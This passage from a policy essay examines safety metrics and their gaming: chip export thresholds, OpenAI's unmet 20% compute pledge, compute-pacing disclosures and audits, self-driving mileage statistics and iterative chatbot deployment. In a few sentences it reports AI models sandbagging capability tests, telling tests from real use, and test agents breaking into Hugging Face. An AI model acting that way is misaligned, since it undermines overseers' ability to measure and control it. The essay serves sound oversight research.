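A sharp threshold encourages companies to design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, even though Nvidia obeyed the rules. Companies also have a reason to improve qualities that a measure leaves out. Nvidia kept its chips' processing performance while BIS would accept a slower link, then restored the link's speed when BIS stopped counting it. A developer who faces a limit on training compute has a similar reason to put more effort into data, distillation or inference.

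A rule is easier to escape if it covers only products that exceed two thresholds at once. A designer can then lower either figure, and will naturally lower the less useful one. If exceeding either threshold triggers the rule, the designer has to lower both. This is a reason for caution about laws that apply their strictest duties only to AI developers above two thresholds at once.

Nvidia's incentives were different, however, because it lost most of the Chinese market for any chip above the export limit. Its behaviour is therefore a better guide to how developers would respond to a compute cap than to a compute threshold used as a first filter.

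Nvidia has to publish its chips' specifications because customers need them, and the 2022 rule used the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A laboratory can check those figures by testing the chip. Anyone could compare the A800 with the A100 and see which number had changed, but BIS still took about a year to close the gap. A training run leaves no comparable public record, so outsiders would find it much harder to notice a model designed to stay just below a threshold.

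## Promising or disclosing a share of compute

The limits discussed so far apply to what a company builds or sells. Companies have also offered compute as evidence of how seriously they take safety, by promising part of it to safety research or publishing how they divide it. The best-known promise, made by OpenAI in 2023, went badly.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. As worded, the pledge was to the problem rather than the team, since OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute. The new work would add to the company's existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

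Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other jobs. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. They said the team drew on an ordinary budget that the company reset every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the problems began, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

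One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The possible readings were far apart. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units a year:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

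On the last reading, nobody could have called the promise broken before the middle of 2027. Even on the first reading, the promise was less generous than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had "secured to date" and not to later purchases. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples annually. If its compute grew at the same rate, an amount equal to 20% of the total in the first year would be 0.7% of the total in the fourth.

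If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI never came near the target, and outsiders had no way to find out until people resigned. Goodhart's law does not explain this failure, because it applies when someone meets a target in a way that defeats its purpose.

### Budget shares and published shares

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two dozen colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries as well as chips, so it covers more of what research needs than compute does. But it is harder to check, because researchers' time is not recorded as exactly as computer use.

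By 2026 at least one leading developer was publishing the share of its research compute that went to safety. On 17 September, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes the division of compute as one of three measurements that the company wants the public to have. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company called the figure conservative because it put any work that advanced safety and capability equally in the capability category.

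The three figures are shares of different things. OpenAI promised a fifth of all the compute it had at one date, Bengio and his colleagues wanted a third of research money, and Anthropic reported six per cent of research compute in one week. That week may not have been typical, since one large training run could shift the proportions considerably.

A small share of compute can still be a large amount. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety received about $360 million in six months. By You's figures, Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million. A company could therefore have cut its safety share sharply since 2023 and still given its safety researchers many times more compute.

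### Dean and Larsen's scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for using shares of compute to slow AI development. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, outsiders would verify the disclosures, and the companies would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. The freed compute could go to serving customers or to safety research.

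A company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which kind of chip, for how long, and with what code, data or model. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would then check the disclosure.

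Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an invented company before and after pacing:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

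The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the left column, non-capabilities research gets 4 of the 68 points for research, or about 6%, which happens to match the figure Anthropic reported.

Dean and Larsen think the disclosures could be manipulated. They worry most about work done on computers missing from the company's own records and about capabilities work labeled as something else. They also warn that Goodharting "can happen without explicit deception". If a hundred borderline projects each need a label, and everybody knows which label keeps the company under its limit, most of the projects will probably get that label.

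They concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies had a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported a 20% capabilities share might have a share of 26%, which is 30% more capabilities work than it disclosed. A cut from 66% would still be easy to see with an error of that size. But nobody has built this auditing system yet, so the estimate deserves less confidence than a measured error rate.

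Compute shares also depend on how auditors convert different chips into a common unit. A company might use 1,000 H100s for capabilities research and 1,000 H20s to serve customers. The capabilities share is 87% if auditors convert by arithmetic speed, where the H20 is far slower, but 46% if they convert by memory speed, where it is slightly faster. Neither conversion is obviously wrong, since training and inference rely on different features of a chip. This is a practical problem for Anthropic, which runs chips from four suppliers. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so that readers could at least see when the ratios change.

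### A smaller share of a larger total

A more basic weakness remains even if every number is correct. A share says nothing about the total, and the total is growing fast. In the next table, 1.00 is all the compute a company has at the start:

| Growth in total compute | Capabilities compute at 66% | Capabilities compute at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Doubles | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| Triples | 1.98 | 0.60 |
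| Quadruples | 2.64 | 0.80 |

If the total triples while the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%, capabilities compute falls by only 9%, from 0.66 to 0.60 of the original total. If the total quadruples with the same cut in share, capabilities compute rises by 21%. Growth on this scale is realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, and its computing power probably grew by more than that because computing gets cheaper as chips improve.

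Defenders of the scheme would compare the columns instead of the rows. Without pacing, the company whose total compute tripled would have had 1.98 units for capabilities work, and the lower share cuts that by 70%. This is the right comparison for judging whether the policy slows a company down, but a constant share slows it only once. After the cut, capabilities compute grows as quickly as the total and returns to its old level when the total has grown 3.3-fold. That takes about 13 months if compute triples every year, or 10 months if it quadruples. Meanwhile, better algorithms would get more out of each operation, as they do under a fixed cap.

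In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. Simple catch-up arithmetic that considers only compute gives a similar delay of 13 to 16 months. Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any particular detail.

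A company that gives up much of its compute could lose proportionally less capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one did. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, training a model with 3.3 times less compute lowers its ability by about 0.2 units, a little over four months of progress at the frontier. This figure understates the full effect, because companies also use capabilities compute for the experiments that produce better methods, and a shortage of experiments would set a company back further each month.

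Reallocation may even help a company's total compute grow. Dean and Larsen's example company raises the share of compute that serves customers from about a fifth to about half. Anthropic says demand for its models exceeds its supply of compute, and it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company in that position could sell much of the extra capacity and buy more chips with the profit. This makes pacing easier for companies to accept, but it also shortens the delay.

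The simplest remedy is to publish the total along with the shares, so that anyone can calculate the absolute amounts. A regulator could also lower the permitted share as the total grew. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scheme, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that governments measure what the models can do and adjust the required shares accordingly. Governments would then not have to rely on the shares alone to track progress, but the policy would depend on capability tests, which companies might try to game by having models underperform.

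### Research that serves both safety and capability

A safety share measures effort, which reduces risk only if the research succeeds and the company acts on it. Safety compute affects the expected harm described earlier only indirectly, by supporting research that may lower the probability of harm per unit, and nobody knows in advance by how much. Extra compute helps most when a shortage of it is holding researchers back. That seems to have been the case at OpenAI, where one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. A team that lacks good ideas or experienced people would get much less from the same amount of compute.

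Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research. When OpenAI announced its 20% promise, it named reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, as a current technique for aligning AI. The same technique made chatbots much more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell. The Superalignment team's central goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Such a system could probably do other AI research too, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still sped up the AI development it was worried about.

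Companies can exploit this overlap without changing any research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 4% for other research. If it reclassified 8 percentage points of mixed work from capabilities to safety, its capabilities share would fall to 58% and its non-capabilities research would triple to 12%.

Anthropic's rule for evenly mixed work prevents some of this. Dean and Larsen go further and count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, whatever it does for safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label too much work as capabilities than too little, because they expect companies to reframe their work. They note that the definition hardest to evade would classify everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but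 they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no compute for improving safety.

Strict definitions would give a company near its limit a reason to drop useful safety research that also makes models better. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting rules to prevent gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. They are writing about cost and compute thresholds, but these aims conflict more with shares, because so much safety research falls near the boundary of the definition. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That keeps the bookkeeping manageable, but it misses important improvements that a few researchers can find with very little compute.

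To avoid having to sort safety research from capabilities research, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, including the code, with limited exceptions. An auditor would check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost of work that also benefited every competitor.

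Publication would also make some safety research worse, because researchers may learn most from experiments on a company's newest models and production code, which the company will not want to reveal. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it if the arrangement worked. In its forecasts, the project assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% of compute directly on capabilities research.

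These difficulties matter more for a safety minimum than for a capabilities limit. A minimum achieves its purpose only if the safety research is good, whereas a limit can slow development even if the freed chips are used to serve customers or sit idle, as long as they stop contributing to new models.

### Auditing inputs when nobody can measure results

Supporters of compute shares can accept most of this and still prefer them to the alternatives. Researchers cannot yet measure how safe a future system will be, and good safety research may take years to prove its worth. Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects that draw power and can log their use. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The United Nations brief *Verification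 of frontier AI* (2025) also names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, since developers cannot do without it.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues more broadly that almost any rule that slows AI development can fail if a company does the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. This includes rules that don't mention compute shares, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the chips they can see do what the company claims and that there are no others. If Lifland is right, an account of where the compute goes would be useful even without a limit on any share.

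OpenAI's broken promise supports this argument. With an agreed formula, an auditor would have found the shortfall after a quarter or two, while Superalignment still had staff. The audit could not have measured the quality of the team's research, but it would have shown that the company was not supplying the compute it had said the research needed.

However, auditing how a company allocates its compute is harder than counting its chips. A meter can confirm that a chip ran for an hour, but someone still has to decide what purpose that hour served. That decision depends on the company's own descriptions, and the auditor may also need the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. Governor Newsom's advisers suggest that state officials might assign auditors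 to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that companies already publish under SB 53 and moving to something like financial reports.

### Compute used to automate AI development

California may soon ask developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which means using AI systems to help build other AI systems. Newsom's November report recommends this disclosure and also recommends letting the government limit the practice. Supporters hope the disclosure will show early whether AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement. CalMatters describes the figure as an amount of computing rather than a proportion, which would avoid the problem that a share can shrink while the total grows.

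The state would still have to define what to count. Suppose an AI agent uses 10 chip-hours to design and launch an experiment that itself uses 10,000. The compute used for automation could be 10 chip-hours, if the state counts only what the agent uses, or 10,010, if it also counts the jobs the agent starts. A company that handed more decisions to its agents without running more experiments would barely change the first figure but could greatly increase the second. Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent started each job, so an auditor could calculate both.

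Such figures are easily confused, and press reports disagreed about what Anthropic's September figures measured. Soni reported that safety's share rose from 6% to 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also gave a range of 6% to 12%, but for "safety monitoring". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of research compute used for AI-driven research. Only the EconoTimes reading would give the kind of figure that California wants. Under either definition, compute measures only the scale of automation, and finding out how much of the research AI can do requires separate measures.

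The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urges companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research, but opposes requiring this by law (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). It would reserve mandatory disclosure for matters such as risk management and incidents. Disclosing compute figures would therefore probably be voluntary, which would put the institute at odds with California's report.

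They also treat reallocation as a conditional measure. Governments would first determine which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company passed that level, governments would encourage it to move resources elsewhere. The Institute for Progress mentions running existing models for customers and developing new applications as possible uses for the compute and staff. This avoids slowing companies whose research poses little danger, whereas a flat 20% share would apply to every company. But somebody would have to notice when a company passed the threshold, and the disclosures that would help are among those the authors want to leave voluntary.

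Voluntary disclosure also favors developers that disclose nothing. Anthropic published its 6% figure and got headlines about how little of its research compute went to safety, while a rival with a lower share could avoid such headlines by not publishing it. Fist and colleagues say that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories, and requiring every large developer to disclose would serve that aim better.

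## Miles driven as evidence that automated cars are safe

Companies that develop automated cars use miles driven as exposure, the volume over which they count crashes. They and their regulators have relied on such figures for more than a decade, far longer than anyone has published incident rates for chatbots or AI agents. Miles also have an advantage over operations or shares of compute, because a company can compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, which governments have long recorded.

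### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their simplest case assumes that nothing goes wrong during the test. Let F be the chance of a failure, such as a death, in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles in a row without a failure is then (1 − F)^n. To support a claim with confidence C, the clean record has to be so long that cars with a failure rate of F would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C:

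(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher (−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^-8)). That is about three times the average distance between deaths, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same test would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

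Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet that caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement would require 11 billion miles. They conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

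The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk. This holds only if the cars meet the same mix of roads, weather and traffic during the count as afterwards, and if their software doesn't change. The formula also treats the human death rate as fixed, although that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The specialist blog Driverless Future argues that researchers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, which changes the required distance slightly, to 291 million miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the statistics behind the estimates in the billions and concludes that millions of miles are typically enough in the United States. He objects to models that use the normal distribution, which the zero-failure formula does not use. In any case, a few million miles without a death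 would provide very little evidence about the risk of death, because average human drivers would cover 10 million miles without one about 90% of the time.

### California's disengagement reports

Counting events that happen more often reduces the number of miles needed to assess safety. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report each year how far they had driven and each time a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls these takeovers disengagements. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The companies' annual reports exclude simulations, private roads, tests in other states and driving under the deployment permits that commercial services use.

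Companies soon used the figures to show progress. Automotive Fleet quotes a Google report that one type of disengagement had fallen from one every 785 miles to one every 5,318 in a year. A change that large may well reflect better software, but a company can also produce one by changing where it drives. Suppose its safety drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If it drives 100,000 miles, half in each, it will report 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If it cuts city driving to 10% of those miles, it will report 19, or one every 5,263 miles, with the same software.

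A company could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the figure and make the tests more dangerous. The rule covered precautionary and routine takeovers too, so it made careful companies look worse. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog defended the reports in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* as the only way for the public to find out what was happening in road tests. The reasons the reports listed for takeovers, such as construction zones, emergency vehicles and poor lane markings, were probably more useful than the disengagement rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used those descriptions to classify the causes of disengagements.

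California dropped disengagement reporting in rules adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report hard braking, cases where a driverless car gets stuck, miles driven in testing and commercial service, and takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second under braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Because that definition is physical, a company can't relabel hard braking as easily as a takeover, though it could program its cars to brake just below the threshold. The malfunction measure, which the industry suggested, leaves more to the company's judgement.

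The new rules still include a minimum mileage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the cars crash fewer than about 6,000 times per 100 million miles, which is more than 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. That is too few miles to show that the cars are safe, but the requirement makes more sense as a first filter, because the manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

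### Tesla's ten billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted on X that "safe unsupervised self-driving" would take about 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) says he was responding to a discussion of whether Nvidia could catch up with Tesla. He had earlier put the threshold for broad regulatory approval at about 6 billion miles, according to TeslaMagz, but Tesla's cars had already passed 7 billion.

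Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that the fleet passed 10 billion miles a few months later, while adding about 29 million a day. The journalist Andrew Hawkins noted that Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), still required a fully attentive driver ready to take over at any moment.

Musk was using miles as a measure of training data, so his figure is more like a compute total than a crash record. This is partly reasonable, because developers need examples of rare situations to train on, and a situation that arises once in 100 million miles should come up about a hundred times in 10 billion. But the figure does not measure how often the software handled those situations correctly, and Musk gave no reason in his post why 10 billion miles should be enough when 6 billion was not.

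Tesla's 10 billion miles exceed the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock estimate would be enough to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. However, a person was watching the road during those miles, so any crash rate calculated from them describes the car and the driver together. If the driver prevented a crash, it doesn't appear in the record, though it would have counted against the software if nobody had been there. Tesla also collected the miles with many versions of its software, and Carscoops reports that only 3.7 billion of the miles were in cities.

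### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs a taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. They drove most of those miles in passenger service, so the total does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release.

Waymo publishes the following crash rates for its cars and for human drivers in the same areas:

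| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about nine. Kalra and Paddock's totals run into the billions of miles partly because they assume an improvement of only 20%, and a much larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

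Waymo estimates crash rates for human drivers from police crash reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most. This matching matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the human rate there, but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

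The comparison also has to match crashes by severity, because Waymo must report even slight contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are missing from police records. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%.

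Waymo still cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and its human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Waymo has no such comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

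Waymo's own researchers did much of the analysis, including the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can check much of it, since Waymo takes its crash data from mandatory federal reports and offers its data for download. It also logs changes to its data and methods (Waymo, 2025). The mileage figures come from Waymo itself, but California's new reporting rules should give the state its own. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. They are right at least about deaths, which Waymo does not compare separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

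A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year while the rate per mile fell. Both can be true if mileage more than tripled. The effect on total harm depends on which trips the taxis replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive more than five times as many miles as the human drivers it replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. But a taxi ride that replaces no human driving adds some risk, however safe the car is.

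### Defects that a good average did not reveal

Waymo had to recall its cars several times while it was publishing these results. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced one of the defects. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then sometimes drive on before the lights went off because the software had classified the car as blocking the bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one while a child was still crossing the road.

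Waymo updated the software by 17 November, and its safety chief told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. This count is itself a flawed measure, because the period after the update was several times longer than the period before it and the fleet was growing, but it shows that the update did not eliminate the problem. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

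Other defects involved flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 after at least 13 cases of cars driving onto closed sections of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). On 5 November, three of its taxis entered a construction zone near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the ban followed corrective measures taken after similar incidents in May.

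Waymo's crash rates could not have revealed the freeway problem, because the comparison covers only surface streets. The rates also exclude cases where a car passes a school bus without causing a crash. The company said it knew of no collisions from the school-bus defect when it issued the recall, and no injuries or collisions from the November construction-zone incidents. Its defenders can reasonably add that any injuries these defects caused on surface streets would appear in the published rates, which are still very low.

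That is a good argument about total harm so far, but it offers little reassurance about rare, severe events. By the same zero-failure method, if cars illegally pass a school bus 19 times without hitting a child, the true chance of a collision could still be as high as 15% per pass, at 95% confidence. Illegal passes are a tiny part of 271 million miles, so even a serious defect may barely change the average until somebody gets hurt.

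### Starting the count again after an update

The school-bus defect also shows why the assumption of unchanged software matters. An update can introduce the same fault into every car in a fleet overnight, while human drivers do not all develop the same bad habit on the same day. Miles driven before the August release were no evidence of how the new version would behave around school buses.

Waymo's main comparison combines driverless miles from every version of its software. The company argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying other car-safety technology often combine products from several manufacturers. It also points out that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown quickly. The time needed to restart the count for a new version depends heavily on which outcome is being measured. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a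 week. The table assumes 4 million and gives the shortest possible test, in which no failure occurs.

| Outcome | Human rate used | Miles needed without a failure | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | Less than 2 days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | Less than 4 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 16 months |

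A large operator could therefore check injury crashes separately for each major release, even allowing extra time because some will occur. If it changed its software every few months, it could not do the same for deaths and would have to rely on other evidence, such as simulation. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also assesses each new release before putting it on the road.

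Restarting the mileage count after every small software update would throw away useful data, since most of the software stays the same. A company could publish its combined record alongside its record since the last major change. Somebody would have to define "major change" in advance, because otherwise the company could classify a change as minor whenever the old record looked better.

Mileage is good evidence of safety when a company compares its cars with human drivers in similar conditions, counts a specific outcome, and starts a new count after major changes. Waymo's figures for injuries on surface streets largely meet the first two requirements, but its headline results do not meet the third. Musk's use of Tesla's 10 billion miles meets none of them.

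## Users served and agent runs: totals, averages and rising risk per run

Developers of chatbots and AI agents also treat heavy use as good for safety. Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The argument is that wide use reveals faults that testing would miss, and that a long record of use without serious harm gives people a reason to trust the product. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

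### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to handle the next. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

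After two years of selling access to its early language models, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it about misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone", partly because the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most.

Another argument for wide release is that it reveals rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases on the first day. But about a hundred people would encounter the fault before the developer had much chance to fix it, which may be acceptable if the fault is a wrong recipe but not if it is an attack on a hospital.

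Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that models now more often tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

Some of the best recent evidence for learning from use comes from small, closely watched deployments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff used it, they saw failures that none of the existing tests had caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most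 concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. To find these problems, both companies needed people who were watching the model and could stop it, rather than hundreds of millions of users.

A clean record is much weaker evidence. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The next day, it announced that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. The earlier statement was about one model's internal use and may have been accurate, but it didn't show what agents would do in a different setting. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 post that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

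Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected that the post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company that relies on release to discover dangers will rarely have such evidence beforehand.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

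If the first rate stays the same, the number of people rises with the number of users. To keep the number level, the rate has to fall:

| Weekly users | People at a rate of 0.15% | Rate that keeps the number at 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 0.15% |
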